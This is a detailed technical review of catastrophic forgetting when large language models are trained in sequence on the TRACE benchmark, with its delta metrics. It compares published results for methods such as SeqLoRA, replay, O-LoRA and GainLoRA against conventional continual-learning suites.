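Most TRACE experiments use the order in the table, from C-STANCE to 20Minuten. Wang and colleagues also ran one model on an alternative order: NumGLUE-cm, NumGLUE-ds, FOMC, 20Minuten, C-STANCE, Py150, MeetingBank, ScienceQA. *Analytic Subspace Routing* (Tong, Pan and colleagues, 2025) reports results for both orders. Zhang and colleagues use only the main order, as does *Gated Integration of Low-Rank Adaptation for Continual Learning of Large Language Models* (2025).

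The task order matters partly because backward transfer (BWT) leaves out the last task, which is 20Minuten in the main order and ScienceQA in the alternative order. The last task also determines what kind of output the model has practised most recently, which is German prose for 20Minuten and picking an option and explaining the choice for ScienceQA. With full fine-tuning, the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA-2 chat model finished with an average score of 48.7 in the main order and 32.9 in the alternative order.

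### The reasoning-augmented version

Wang and colleagues also made a version of TRACE whose target outputs include reasoning. They had noticed that a model's score on a general reasoning test rose after training on ScienceQA but fell after training on the other tasks, and they suspected that the explanations in ScienceQA were the reason.

To add explanations to every task, domain experts wrote prompts, and annotators worked through three examples per task by hand. GPT-4 then wrote reasoning for every item. The researchers compared its answers with the correct ones, read a sample of 100 outputs, and approved 94% of the sample. The new prompts tell the model to give its reasoning before the answer, except for Py150, where the line of code comes first. In this version, NumGLUE targets include the working as well as the number. Wang and colleagues trained on only 500 items per task when they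 tested this approach.

Papers that report "TRACE" results may have used either version. Tong and colleagues say they used the reasoning-augmented data, while the sample outputs in Zhang and colleagues' paper are plain answers without reasoning. But Zhang and colleagues took some of their comparison figures from earlier publications, and their figures for three methods match Tong and colleagues' to two decimal places. Progressive Prompts, for example, has an average score of 29.41 and a BWT of −5.79 in both papers. Zhang and colleagues' comparison therefore appears to mix results from the two versions.

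### The three delta measures

To detect losses outside the eight tasks, Wang and colleagues added three measures that compare the trained model with the original one. The general ability delta uses M general tests that are not in the training sequence. It takes the change in each score since before the sequence began, then averages:

General ability delta = sum of (score on test i after task t − score on test i before the sequence) for i = 1 to M, divided by M

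The instruction following delta and the safety delta have the same form but use different tests:

Instruction following delta = sum of (score on instruction set i after task t − score before the sequence) for i = 1 to N, divided by N

Safety delta = sum of (score on safety set i after task t − score before the sequence) for i = 1 to L, divided by L

N and L are the numbers of instruction and safety sets. In all three, a negative value means the model has become worse, provided that higher scores are better.

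| Measure | Test | What it contains |
|---|---|---|
| General ability | MMLU | Multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects |
| General ability | GSM8K | School maths problems |
| General ability | BBH | 23 difficult reasoning tasks |
| General ability | TyDiQA | Questions about a passage, in 11 languages |
| General ability | BoolQ | Yes-or-no questions about a passage |
| General ability | PIQA | Questions about everyday physical common sense |
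| Instruction following | Self-Instruct | 175 requests, such as writing an email or a program |
| Instruction following | LIMA | 300 requests, mainly from online question-and-answer forums |
| Safety | CoNa | 178 requests for hateful speech |

Suppose a model's GSM8K score falls by 20 points and its other five general scores rise by 2 points each. The general ability delta is then (−20 + 10) / 6, or about −1.7. A small delta can hide a large loss on one test, so the six separate scores are more informative.

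The delta also depends on how the researchers run the tests. Before any TRACE training, LLaMA-2-7B-Chat scored 70.6 on BoolQ in Wang and colleagues' experiments and 79.8 in Tong and colleagues', so a trained model's score should be compared only with a baseline from the same test set-up. Copying the formula can also cause errors, because *Continual Learning for Large Language Models* uses T as the divisor in all three deltas, and elsewhere in the paper T stands for the number of training tasks. Anyone who took this literally would divide the changes on six general tests by eight, which makes the delta a quarter smaller.

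### Instruction following and safety in practice

Wang and colleagues used win rates judged by GPT-4 to approximate the instruction following and safety deltas, instead of calculating them from their formulas. For each request, GPT-4 compared an answer from the original model with one from the trained model and chose the more helpful or, for the safety test, the less harmful. It could also declare a tie. It judged each pair twice, with the answers in swapped positions, because a judge may favour whichever answer comes first. The researchers did this for the two LLaMA-2 chat models.

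A win rate shows how often one model's answer beats the other's, but not how good either answer is, whereas the formula requires a separate score for each model. A tie on the safety test could mean that both models refused a hateful request or that both complied. A trained model could also seem safer because it had lost the ability to write a coherent paragraph. CoNa covers only hateful speech, so it cannot show whether the model has become more willing to help with fraud or weapons.

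The instruction test may also slightly favour replay, because some of its requests come from LIMA, which Wang and colleagues use as replay data.

### What the deltas add to BWT

BWT and the deltas start from different baselines, so the same method can look very different on each. Tong and colleagues train a separate LoRA adapter for each TRACE task and use a router to select the adapter for each input. Each adapter stays fixed after training on its task ends, and in their experiments the router always selected the right adapter for inputs from earlier tasks, so BWT was exactly zero.

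The average score on the six general tests nevertheless fell from 47.8 to 46.5, a general ability delta of −1.3. The original weights had not changed, and the router was supposed to send general questions to the original model. Most likely, it sometimes sent them to a task adapter instead. A user would experience this as a loss of ability, although the original model could still have answered the questions.

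## What did models lose after training on TRACE?

Wang and colleagues ran the original TRACE experiment in 2023 on five open chat models: LLaMA-2-Chat and Vicuna v1.5, each in 7-billion and 13-billion-parameter versions, and the 7-billion-parameter Baichuan 2. All five are small and old by today's standards, but later papers still use the results as baselines. After full fine-tuning on the eight tasks, the models still did fairly well on most of them, but they could solve almost none of the school maths problems in GSM8K.

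### Scores on the trained tasks

The researchers compared four conditions. For in-context learning, they put six worked examples in the prompt and did not change the model's weights. For the other three, they trained the model on the tasks in the main order, using full fine-tuning, SeqLoRA or replay. The table gives average accuracy after the last task, with backward transfer (BWT) in brackets.

| Model | In-context learning | SeqLoRA | Full fine-tuning | Replay |
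|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2-7B-Chat | 38.9 | 12.7 (−45.7) | 48.7 (−8.3) | 55.5 (+2.6) |
| LLaMA-2-13B-Chat | 41.9 | 28.0 (−36.5) | 49.9 (−7.0) | 56.6 (+0.4) |
| Vicuna-7B | 42.2 | 33.4 (−23.7) | 49.2 (−8.4) | 55.3 (+0.2) |
| Vicuna-13B | 46.9 | 31.6 (−28.4) | 51.7 (−5.9) | 56.9 (+0.6) |
| Baichuan2-7B | 44.6 | 43.8 (−9.0) | 43.4 (−15.4) | 51.7 (+1.1) |

Full fine-tuning caused moderate forgetting. The smaller LLaMA-2 lost between 3 and 13 points on each earlier task. With replay, backward transfer was slightly positive for every model.

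SeqLoRA did much worse. After training with it, all five models scored lower on these tasks than the original models did with six examples in the prompt.

Most of the smaller LLaMA-2's collapse under SeqLoRA happened at the last step, when it trained on the German simplification task 20Minuten. Its average score on the seven earlier tasks fell from 34.0 to 9.2. ScienceQA fell from 53.5 to exactly 0, and predicting the next line of Python code fell from 45.2 to 0.4. Random guessing would get some multiple-choice science questions right, so the model had probably stopped giving its answers in the required form. The larger LLaMA-2 still scored 68.0 on ScienceQA after the same step.

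The 12.7 figure is therefore a poor guide to how much models generally forget with LoRA, and later papers report very different SeqLoRA scores on TRACE. Wang and colleagues recommend full fine-tuning over LoRA when the trained tasks are the priority. But their LoRA runs used ten times the learning rate of their full fine-tuning runs and at least as many passes through each data set. Baichuan 2 also forgot more with full fine-tuning than with LoRA.

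### Scores on the general tests

Wang and colleagues also gave each model six general tests before and after the sequence. These are the results for LLaMA-2-7B-Chat:

| Test | Before | Full fine-tuning | SeqLoRA | Replay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (knowledge) | 46.56 | 46.43 | 42.28 | 47.04 |
| GSM8K (maths) | 26.08 | 3.49 | 14.71 | 3.03 |
| BBH (reasoning) | 40.23 | 30.11 | 33.61 | 36.61 |
| TyDiQA (11 languages) | 23.47 | 33.23 | 21.72 | 31.57 |
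| BoolQ (reading) | 70.55 | 77.89 | 53.43 | 75.75 |
| PIQA (common sense) | 76.22 | 76.50 | 75.19 | 75.30 |
| General ability delta | 0 | −2.58 | −7.03 | −2.31 |

GSM8K has 1,319 test questions, so full fine-tuning reduced the number of correct answers from 344 to 46. The general ability delta almost hides this, because it averages the six changes:

(−0.13 − 22.59 − 10.12 + 9.76 + 7.34 + 0.28) / 6 = −15.46 / 6 = −2.58

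The delta averages the changes on six tests, so a loss of 22.6 points on GSM8K becomes an average loss of 2.6. The other five tests gained 1.4 points on average. The delta also ranks the methods misleadingly for anyone who cares about maths. SeqLoRA has the worst delta in the table, mainly because of BoolQ, but it kept four times as much of the GSM8K score as full fine-tuning did.

The maths result is the most consistent one in the paper:

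| GSM8K score | Before | Full fine-tuning | SeqLoRA | Replay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2-7B-Chat | 26.08 | 3.49 | 14.71 | 3.03 |
| LLaMA-2-13B-Chat | 43.14 | 2.12 | 24.72 | 2.96 |
| Vicuna-7B | 23.65 | 3.87 | 18.89 | 4.78 |
| Vicuna-13B | 36.09 | 2.81 | 22.14 | 3.11 |
| Baichuan2-7B | 33.21 | 4.25 | 22.74 | 8.19 |

The paper's abstract gives the larger LLaMA-2's starting score as 28.8%, but the main results and the appendix both give 43.14%. The score therefore fell by 41 points, not the 27 that the abstract implies.

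Later work also found a milder loss with LoRA. In *Gated Integration of Low-Rank Adaptation for Continual Learning of Large Language Models*, LLaMA-2-7B-Chat scored 26.54 on GSM8K before training on TRACE and between 13.42 and 21.30 afterward, across four LoRA-based methods.

The larger models lost more on the general tests. After full fine-tuning, the delta was −13.32 for the larger LLaMA-2 and −2.58 for the smaller one. Part of the difference comes from GSM8K, where the larger model started with a higher score and both ended near zero. But MMLU scores also fell by 12.7 points for the larger LLaMA-2 and 18.2 for the larger Vicuna, compared with 0.1 and 1.8 for the smaller versions.

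TyDiQA scores rose after full fine-tuning in all five models. Wang and colleagues suggest that the Chinese and German tasks helped, but TyDiQA includes neither language. In the larger LLaMA-2, the share of Korean answers that matched the reference exactly rose from under 1% to 40%, while the English score fell. German news and Chinese social media are unlikely to have improved its Korean that much. The chat model may instead have learned to answer briefly, which would raise its score because TyDiQA's scoring penalises extra words and its reference answers are short. The same habit could do great damage in maths, where the model needs to write out its working.

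### Replay protected the trained tasks but not maths

Models trained with replay did poorly on GSM8K, which testing them only on the trained tasks would not have shown. The smaller LLaMA-2 ended with higher scores on all seven earlier tasks than it had just after learning them, but it solved only 40 of the 1,319 GSM8K questions, fewer than after full fine-tuning without replay. The other four models also had a positive BWT and a GSM8K score below 9.

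This is strong evidence for measuring general abilities separately, but weaker evidence that the training tasks have to be difficult. BWT on TRACE did not show the loss. Both this loss and the fall in MMLU after training on the standard suite appeared only on tests from outside the training sequence.

Replay protected some general abilities. It raised the final BBH score from 30.11 to 36.61 for the smaller LLaMA-2 and from 19.47 to 36.52 for the larger one. It failed on maths, possibly because replaying NumGLUE's bare-number answers gives the model more practice at skipping the working. The general examples from LIMA would do little to counter this.

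### Instruction following fell, and most safety verdicts were ties

GPT-4 compared how well the trained and original models followed instructions. After full fine-tuning, the trained model won 12% of the comparisons, tied 30% and lost 58%. With replay it won 15% and lost 55%, so replay helped only slightly here too. Wang and colleagues found the largest decline with LoRA. GPT-4 was told to ignore length, but a model that has learned to give one-letter answers will often leave out things a user wanted, so some of these losses may also come from brevity.

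For safety, GPT-4 rated most pairs of answers from the original and trained models as equally harmful, and Wang and colleagues conclude that training on ordinary tasks leaves safety largely unaffected. However, the pairs that weren't ties suggest a small decline. *Sculpting Subspaces* (2025), which tests another method on TRACE, reports that the model trained with replay tied with the original in 88% of comparisons and gave the more harmful answer in the other 12%, which would be about 21 of the 178 requests.

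### ScienceQA raised one score and wiped out another

Wang and colleagues measured both LLaMA-2 models on BBH, a reasoning test, after each training stage. Scores rose after ScienceQA and fell after the other tasks, even the two NumGLUE tasks, which consist of arithmetic problems. The researchers attribute the improvement to the reasoning in the ScienceQA answers.

The explanation is plausible, but this result alone only weakly supports it. ScienceQA came fifth, after four tasks with no reasoning in their answers, so part of the rise may be recovery from earlier damage. ScienceQA also differs from the other tasks in subject and form. A fairer comparison would be between models trained on the same questions with and without reasoning in the answers.

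ScienceQA had the opposite effect on FOMC, the monetary policy task. Under full fine-tuning, all five models scored between 0 and 3% on FOMC right after training on ScienceQA. The smaller LLaMA-2 fell from 65.8% to 0, then recovered to 59.5% after the next task, NumGLUE-cm. That task consists of arithmetic problems, so it can't have retaught the model about interest rates. FOMC answers must be exactly A, B or C, and ScienceQA had just trained the model to follow its choice with reasons. The most likely explanation is that the model kept giving reasons on FOMC, then stopped when NumGLUE-cm taught it to answer briefly.

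Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, found the same pattern with the newer LLaMA-3-8B-Instruct. Its scores on FOMC and C-STANCE both fell to 0 after training on ScienceQA, then rose back to 62.4 and 41.8 after training on NumGLUE-cm.

This also explains most of the difference between the two task orders. ScienceQA comes last in the alternative order, so no later task can reverse its effect, and the smaller LLaMA-2 finished with 0 on both FOMC and C-STANCE. If the model had kept its scores on both tasks from just before ScienceQA, its average accuracy would have been 46.0 instead of 32.9, and its BWT −7.0 instead of −22.1. Those figures are close to the 48.7 and −8.3 of the main order.

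### Training with written reasoning

The BBH result led Wang and colleagues to a method they call reasoning-augmented continual learning, which is ordinary sequential training on the version of TRACE with written reasoning in its targets. These are their results for LLaMA-2-7B-Chat, with a tenth of the normal data in the first two rows:

| Targets | Examples per task | Average accuracy | BWT |
|---|---|---|---|
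| Plain answers | 500 | 23.0 | −19 |
| Reasoning and answers | 500 | 46.6 | −13.5 |
| Plain answers | 5,000 | 48.7 | −8.3 |

Reasoning appears to double the average and nearly make up for the missing data partly because the baseline of 23.0 is unusually weak. That baseline includes scores of 0 on FOMC and NumGLUE-ds. The paper's appendix reports a better plain run, which averaged 39.1 with the same 500 examples per task and five passes through the data. Compared with that run, the gain from reasoning is 7.5 points instead of 23.6.

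The weak baseline has also distorted later comparisons. *Sculpting Subspaces* lists plain sequential fine-tuning on TRACE with an average accuracy of 23.0, taken from the 500-example run, and a BWT of −8.3, taken from the 5,000-example run. Its own method averages 48.4, which is more than twice the listed baseline but no better than the 48.7 that plain fine-tuning reached with 5,000 examples.

The clearest gain from reasoning was in arithmetic. Just after training on NumGLUE-cm, the model scored 69.1 with reasoning, compared with 38.3 after training on 5,000 answers without it. On a test that appears to have 81 questions, that is 56 correct instead of 31, a difference too large to be due to chance. Much of the gain was lost by the end of the sequence, when the score had fallen to 46.9.

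Answer format also remained a problem with reasoning. The FOMC score fell from 47.6 to 0.2 after training on the Python task, the only one that puts the answer before the reasoning, then rose to 56.3 after ScienceQA. In the runs without reasoning, ScienceQA had wiped out the FOMC score, so its effect seems to depend on whether the two tasks ask for the same kind of answer.

On GSM8K, the model trained with reasoning scored about 16.2, which is 12.7 points more than after plain full fine-tuning and recovers a little over half of the loss. But the plain model had trained on ten times as many examples, and more training usually does more damage. Wang and colleagues mention the smaller amount of training as an advantage of their method. Some of the 12.7 points may therefore come from training on fewer examples rather than from reasoning. Training a plain model on 500 examples and testing it on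 GSM8K would separate the two effects.

Instruction following improved a little, with 20% wins and 50% losses against the original model.

### Did the models lose maths, or the habit of showing their working?

GSM8K accuracy may have collapsed partly because the models learned from NumGLUE to answer with only a number. Models of this size usually need to write out intermediate steps to solve GSM8K problems, so a model that answers with only a number will get most of them wrong, even if it could still solve them step by step.

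An older experiment shows how strong such habits can be. *Two-stage LLM Fine-tuning with Less Specialization and More Generalization* (2022) fine-tuned a model on RTE, an inference task with the answers "True" and "False". It then asked the model to translate from English to German, with one example in the prompt. After 500 training steps, more than 99% of the model's outputs were "True" or "False". A fine-tuned model may ignore the worked solutions in a GSM8K prompt just as easily.

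The scoring of the general tests suggests the same thing. For MMLU, BoolQ and PIQA, Wang and colleagues compared the probabilities the model gave to the possible answers, so the model did not have to write anything. After full fine-tuning, the smaller LLaMA-2's scores held steady or improved on all three. Its scores fell only on GSM8K and BBH, the two tests whose prompts ask for step-by-step reasoning.

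Individual BBH tasks give more direct evidence. These are scores for the larger LLaMA-2:

| BBH task | Random guessing | Before | Full fine-tuning | Replay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Put three objects in order from clues | 33 | 75.6 | 1.6 | 43.6 |
| Do these directions lead back to the start? | 50 | 65.6 | 4.0 | 60.0 |
| Is the last person in a chain of claims truthful? | 50 | 92.4 | 4.4 | 61.2 |

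A model that could no longer reason but still answered "yes" or "no" would score about 50 on the last two tasks, so the model that scored 4 hardly ever gave a usable answer. With replay, the model answered in the right form again, but its score on the last task was still 31 points lower than at the start. It may have been answering without working through the claims, or have become worse at working through them.

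More recent studies can distinguish these two possibilities because reasoning models separate their reasoning from their answers. Twist, Yannakoudakis and Zhang (2026), in *Reasoning-Trace Collapse*, fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on chemistry questions whose answers had no separate reasoning. The model then produced complete reasoning for only 60% of GSM8K questions. It was right on 98% of those and on 80% overall, which implies about 53% on the rest. Most errors therefore came from questions where the reasoning was missing or incomplete. However, the model may have skipped reasoning more often on harder questions, in which case the gap overstates the effect of skipping it.

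*Fine Until Fine-Tuned Further* (2026) describes a model that had learned to reason by training on the same solutions many times. After further training on answers alone, its median response was 103 tokens long, compared with 1,294 for a model trained without the repetition. Prompting it to start reasoning did not restore the ability, but a few training updates did.

Other results suggest that habit explains only part of the loss. In *On the Impact of Fine-Tuning on Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2024), fine-tuned models scored lower on GSM8K even though the prompts asked for reasoning before the answer. *Stabilizing language models under continual learning via condition-anchored distillation* (2026) scores the form of GSM8K answers separately from their correctness. Its method helped Qwen models keep the required form after later training but did not consistently improve their accuracy.

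The larger LLaMA-2 fell from 81 to 49 on MMLU's questions about US foreign policy and from 79 to 42 on those about marketing. The MMLU losses of the larger TRACE models are also hard to explain by a habit of giving brief answers, because the researchers compared the probabilities that the models gave to the answer choices and didn't have them write anything. Training on A, B and C answers might have made a model less likely to choose D, but that is a different habit from leaving out the reasoning.

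Much of the fall to 2 or 3% on GSM8K probably came from a habit of answering without writing out the steps. The exact share is uncertain because the published scores don't separate wrong answers that were bare numbers from failed attempts at a solution. Reading a few hundred of the models' answers would largely settle this.

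## Do the same methods forget more on TRACE than on conventional suites?

Methods with little or no protection against forgetting usually forget more on TRACE than on conventional suites, often two to four times as much, while well-protected methods lose only a few points on either. The reason for this difference is harder to establish, because TRACE also differs from conventional suites in length, task type, scoring and amount of training, and few researchers have run the same method on both while holding everything else fixed.

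### Four classification tasks and TRACE

Zhang and colleagues tested their method, SAE-FD, on TRACE and on four text-classification tasks. After each task, SAE-FD stores 200 examples along with the model's internal activity on them, and during later training it penalises changes in that activity. It makes the comparison with a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that breaks the activity down into many features, only a few of them active at once. These are the results for LLaMA-2-7B-Chat, with backward transfer (BWT) in brackets:

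| Method | Four classification tasks | TRACE |
|---|---|---|
| SeqLoRA | 85.62 (−4.71) | 34.30 (−18.50) |
| SAE-FD | 88.25 (−0.89) | 52.70 (−0.46) |

SeqLoRA, the unprotected baseline, forgot about four times as much on TRACE as on the classification tasks. SAE-FD forgot slightly less on TRACE than on those tasks, so a more demanding suite does not increase forgetting for every method. SAE-FD led SeqLoRA by 2.6 points on the classification tasks and 18.4 on TRACE, so TRACE shows far more clearly that the protection works.

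The fourfold difference is less secure than it looks, because the SeqLoRA figures for TRACE and for the classification tasks come from different experimenters. Zhang and colleagues used published results where they could, and Zhou and colleagues report the same two TRACE figures to the second decimal. When Zhang and colleagues ran SeqLoRA on TRACE themselves, it averaged 38.21, but they give no BWT for that run. If the model had first learned the tasks about as well as in the published run or in the SAE-FD run, its BWT would be between −14 and −17, still at least three times the loss on the classification tasks.

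The classification scores are also suspiciously high. A model with no protection against forgetting finished at 85.6 here, while T5-large reaches only about 80 when it trains on all four tasks of the standard suite at once. The best published LLaMA-2 method that Zhang and colleagues list scored 81.1. They suspect a difference in evaluation protocol and advise caution in comparing papers.

In Zhou and colleagues' tests of LLaMA-2 on the standard suite, SeqLoRA finished 6 points below their best method. If SeqLoRA initially matched that method's final score on each task, it then lost about 8 points on each of the three earlier tasks. By this rough estimate, forgetting on TRACE is a little over twice as large as on the standard suite, not four times.

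### Which tasks account for the loss on TRACE?

An average of −15 or −18 could mean that a model lost a little of everything or a great deal of one thing. Zhang and colleagues give the scores for each task in a SeqLoRA run with Vicuna-7B, a chat model built on LLaMA-2:

| Task | Just after learning | At the end | Change | Share of total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C-STANCE | 51.0 | 43.4 | −7.6 | 7% |
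| FOMC | 70.8 | 49.6 | −21.2 | 20% |
| MeetingBank | 62.6 | 16.0 | −46.6 | 43% |
| Py150 | 46.6 | 36.5 | −10.1 | 9% |
| ScienceQA | 80.0 | 71.4 | −8.6 | 8% |
| NumGLUE-cm | 44.4 | 33.3 | −11.1 | 10% |
| NumGLUE-ds | 54.2 | 51.4 | −2.8 | 3% |

The changes add up to −108 points, which gives a BWT of −15.4 over seven tasks. MeetingBank, the summarisation task, accounts for 43% of the total. Without it, the average loss would be 10.2 points.

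Scores fell less on the harder tasks. The four tasks on which the model never got above 55 lost 7.9 points on average, while the three on which it did best lost 25.5. The task that fell furthest is the only one of the seven that asks for a paragraph of English prose. The model may have lost the ability to summarise or merely started to write in a different form, but either way the type of output seems to matter more here than difficulty.

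Long outputs don't fully explain the difference. The five tasks with short answers lost 10.3 points on average, more than twice the 4.7 that SeqLoRA lost on the classification tasks. FOMC, in which the model chooses one of three labels as it might in a conventional task, lost 21 points. It differs from a conventional task in the training that follows it. After FOMC, the model trains on meeting summaries, Python, science questions, arithmetic and German, whereas a model that has learned to classify news stories usually moves on to another classification task.

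Some of the small losses are also misleading. C-STANCE has three possible answers, so guessing would score about 33 if the classes are balanced. After training, the model scored only 18 points above that, and it then lost 7.6 of those points, or 43%. By the same measure, FOMC lost 57%, so the gap between the two tasks is smaller than it looks from their raw losses of 7.6 and 21.2 points. NumGLUE-ds lost only 2.8 points, but only one task came after it. The loss on NumGLUE-cm amounts to nine questions, if that test set has 81.

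This is a single run of one model in one task order, and the pattern does not hold everywhere. In Wang and colleagues' original SeqLoRA run with LLaMA-2, scores on ScienceQA and Py150 fell to about zero, but Vicuna kept most of its score on both.

A single easily forgotten task can also account for much of a method's apparent benefit. When Zhang and colleagues added replay to SeqLoRA on the same model, the average final score rose from 40.2 to 49.7. MeetingBank contributed 5.1 of those 9.5 points because its final score was 56.6 instead of 16.0. On ScienceQA, the model lost 8.6 points with or without replay, although it had initially learned the task better with replay.

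### Does the length of the sequence explain the difference?

TRACE has eight tasks, twice as many as the usual standard suite, so more training follows each early task. Results from Zhou and colleagues suggest that length matters. They report a BWT for O-LoRA of −3.26 on the standard suite, −7.03 on the long suite and −7.16 on TRACE. Judged by these figures alone, the long suite's 15 conventional tasks cause about as much forgetting as TRACE's eight.

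The three figures may not describe the same model. The TRACE result is for LLaMA-2-7B-Chat, but Zhou and colleagues do not say which model produced the other two. The SeqLoRA figures in the same table fit only T5-large, which suggests that the whole table is for T5-large. But O-LoRA's figures fit either model, and IncLoRA's fit LLaMA-2 better, so the table may mix the two. IncLoRA adds a new adapter for each task and freezes the old ones. If the model was T5-large, its results on the standard suite imply an average of 71.6 just after learning each task, nearly 8 points below SeqLoRA's. If it was LLaMA-2, they imply an average of 78.9, which is about normal.

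Even taken at face value, the O-LoRA figures are consistent with an effect of task type. Going from the standard suite's 4 conventional tasks to the long suite's 15 added 3.8 points of forgetting. At that rate, eight conventional tasks would produce about 4.6 points of forgetting, compared with 7.2 on TRACE. The loss on TRACE was also larger relative to the initial scores, since O-LoRA averaged about 49 there just after learning each task and about 77 on the long suite. The long suite also adds inference and reading comprehension, so some of its extra forgetting may come from the variety of tasks rather than their number.

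The average accuracies for LLaMA-2 suggest that the length of the task sequence has little effect on SeqLoRA, the unprotected baseline. SeqLoRA finished 6.0 points behind the best method on 4 conventional tasks, 7.5 behind on 15, and 11.2 behind on the 8 tasks of TRACE.

A better test would compare two sequences of equal length, and Liang and Li (2025) come close to this in *Gated Integration of Low-Rank Adaptation for Continual Learning of Language Models*. They trained T5-large on the long suite, and separately on 15 tasks from SuperNI, a large collection of instruction tasks. The SuperNI sequence has three tasks each of dialogue generation, information extraction, question answering, summarisation and sentiment analysis. It has the mixture of outputs that the conventional suites lack, although it isn't TRACE.

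Their own method, GainLoRA, gives each new task an adapter and a small gate that controls how strongly the adapter acts on a given input. They constrain the gate so that its value stays close to zero on inputs from earlier tasks, which leaves the old answers almost unchanged. GainLoRA can be added to O-LoRA or to InfLoRA, a method that keeps new adapters from interfering with the training signals of old tasks. EWC is an older method that penalises changes to the weights that mattered most for earlier tasks. The table shows forgetting rates, averaged here over two task orders, so higher numbers are worse:

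| Method | 15 classification tasks | 15 mixed tasks |
|---|---|---|
| SeqLoRA | 36.6 | 47.8 |
| EWC | 28.3 | 28.5 |
| IncLoRA | 14.8 | 39.2 |
| O-LoRA | 3.9 | 15.6 |
| InfLoRA | 3.8 | 8.3 |
| GainLoRA with O-LoRA | 2.8 | 2.6 |
| GainLoRA with InfLoRA | 1.0 | 2.5 |

With the same number of tasks, O-LoRA forgot four times as much on the mixed tasks, and InfLoRA about twice as much. This is the best evidence that sequence length alone does not explain the difference. The increase was smaller on the larger T5-XL, where O-LoRA's forgetting rose from 3.1 to 8.9. The exceptions were EWC, which forgot heavily on both sets of tasks, and GainLoRA with O-LoRA, which forgot little on either.

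For SeqLoRA, the difference between the two sets of tasks is larger when forgetting is measured as a share of the initial score rather than in points lost. Its figures imply that it averaged roughly 76 on the classification tasks and 52 on the mixed tasks just after learning each one. Its final averages were 42 and 7, so it kept more than half of its score on the classification tasks and about a seventh on the mixed ones.

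The mixed tasks are not especially specialised or difficult to understand. One of them, the film-review task SST-2, is also in the long suite. The result therefore supports the argument for varied tasks more than the one for hard tasks.

The comparison is not fully controlled. Liang and Li used smaller adapters for the mixed tasks and scored 12 of the 15 by ROUGE-L instead of accuracy. They also took the rival methods' settings from the original implementations and searched for better ones where the results were disappointing, so the amount of tuning may differ between the two columns.

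Liang and Li also ran versions of LLaMA-2-7B on TRACE and the 15 mixed tasks, and found more forgetting on the mixed tasks. O-LoRA's forgetting rate was 8.1 on TRACE and averaged 18.0 on the mixed tasks. For GainLoRA with O-LoRA, the rates were 1.0 and 5.3. The mixed sequence is nearly twice as long, so length may well add to forgetting when the tasks are varied.

### Does the ranking of methods change with the suite?

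For someone choosing a method, the size of the forgetting figures matters less than whether a conventional suite would lead to the wrong choice. In the results of Liang and Li, the weakest method stays the same but the order above it changes. These are average accuracies, again over two orders for T5-large:

| Method | 15 classification tasks, T5-large | 15 mixed tasks, T5-large | TRACE, LLaMA-2-7B-Chat |
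|---|---|---|---|
| O-LoRA | 71.1 | 29.6 | 41.0 |
| InfLoRA | 75.5 | 39.7 | 47.7 |
| GainLoRA with O-LoRA | 74.7 | 47.3 | 48.1 |
| GainLoRA with InfLoRA | 77.8 | 46.3 | 49.2 |

InfLoRA without a gate beats O-LoRA with one by 0.8 points on the classification tasks but trails it by 7.7 on the mixed tasks. The gate adds 3.6 points to O-LoRA's score on the long suite, 7.1 on TRACE and 17.7 on the mixed tasks, so a researcher who used only the long suite would seriously underestimate its effect.

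Zhou and colleagues give LLaMA-2 results on all three suites for only three methods. PS-LoRA ranks first, O-LoRA second and SeqLoRA last on every suite. The gaps between them vary, but TRACE, the harder suite, does not widen them all. O-LoRA leads SeqLoRA by 1.2 points on the standard suite, 2.5 on the long suite and 8.5 on TRACE, while PS-LoRA's lead over O-LoRA shrinks from about 5 points on both conventional suites to 2.7 on TRACE.

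Rankings also change between the two conventional suites, so such changes are not unique to TRACE. *CoDe-LoRA* (Liu, Fang and He, 2026) lists T5 results in which CLoRA beats O-LoRA by 3.2 points on the standard suite but loses to it by 1.5 points on the long one.

One possible reason is that some methods gain or lose from similarity between tasks. O-LoRA keeps the updates for different tasks apart, which prevents interference but also stops a new task from building on a related one. Liu and colleagues trained O-LoRA on one order of the standard suite with and without the penalty that enforces this separation. Removing the penalty raised their measure of transfer to the next task, taken before any training on that task, from 43.7 to 49.5. O-LoRA should lose less of this transfer on TRACE, where the tasks have less in common, than on a suite of similar tasks.

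That explanation predicts that O-LoRA should do relatively well on TRACE, and in at least one study it does not. Siddika, Hossen and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Subspace-to-Expert Sharing for Task-Agnostic Continual Learning*, compared O-LoRA with SeqLoRA on three models:

| Model | SeqLoRA on TRACE | O-LoRA on TRACE |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2-7B | 42.0 (−9.7) | 40.3 (−11.8) |
| LLaMA-3-8B | 46.9 (−12.3) | 49.5 (−9.1) |
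| Qwen3-4B | 45.7 (−8.0) | 45.1 (−9.9) |

O-LoRA forgot more than the unprotected baseline on two of the three models. Most of these differences are too small to trust, given two runs per model and standard deviations of 1 to 3 points, but they are far from the 8.5-point lead that Zhou and colleagues report on the same suite.

Results from Siddika and colleagues also show that conventional suites can still separate good methods from better ones. Their method, SETA, splits each task's updates into parts that later tasks may share and parts that it freezes. On TRACE, it beat the strongest rival by 1.1 to 1.7 points. On the conventional suites, where they tested it with Qwen3-4B, it led by at most 5.5 points, though the typical lead may be much smaller.

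### How much does the unprotected baseline vary?

Published figures for how much SeqLoRA forgets on TRACE with LLaMA-2-7B vary widely, so any comparison with conventional suites depends on which figure is used. The last column below shows the average score just after the model learned each task, calculated from average accuracy and BWT.

| Source | Average accuracy | BWT | Implied average just after learning |
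|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | 12.7 | −45.7 | 52.7 |
| Zhou and colleagues | 34.3 | −18.5 | 50.5 |
| Zhang and colleagues, own run | 38.2 | – | – |
| Siddika and colleagues | 42.0 | −9.7 | 50.5 |

The first three rows are for the chat version of the model. Siddika and colleagues say only that they used LLaMA-2-7B.

An unprotected model loses 10 points on TRACE in one group's experiment and 46 in another's. Nearly all of this difference comes from how much the models forgot, because they had learned the tasks almost equally well, with average scores between 50 and 53 where the figures allow the calculation.

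This range is wider than the difference between suites that it is meant to help measure. Compared with the loss of 4.7 points on four classification tasks, Wang and colleagues' result would mean that TRACE causes almost ten times as much forgetting, and Siddika and colleagues' result would mean twice as much. Compared with the estimate of 8 points for LLaMA-2 on the standard suite, Siddika and colleagues' result would show hardly any difference.

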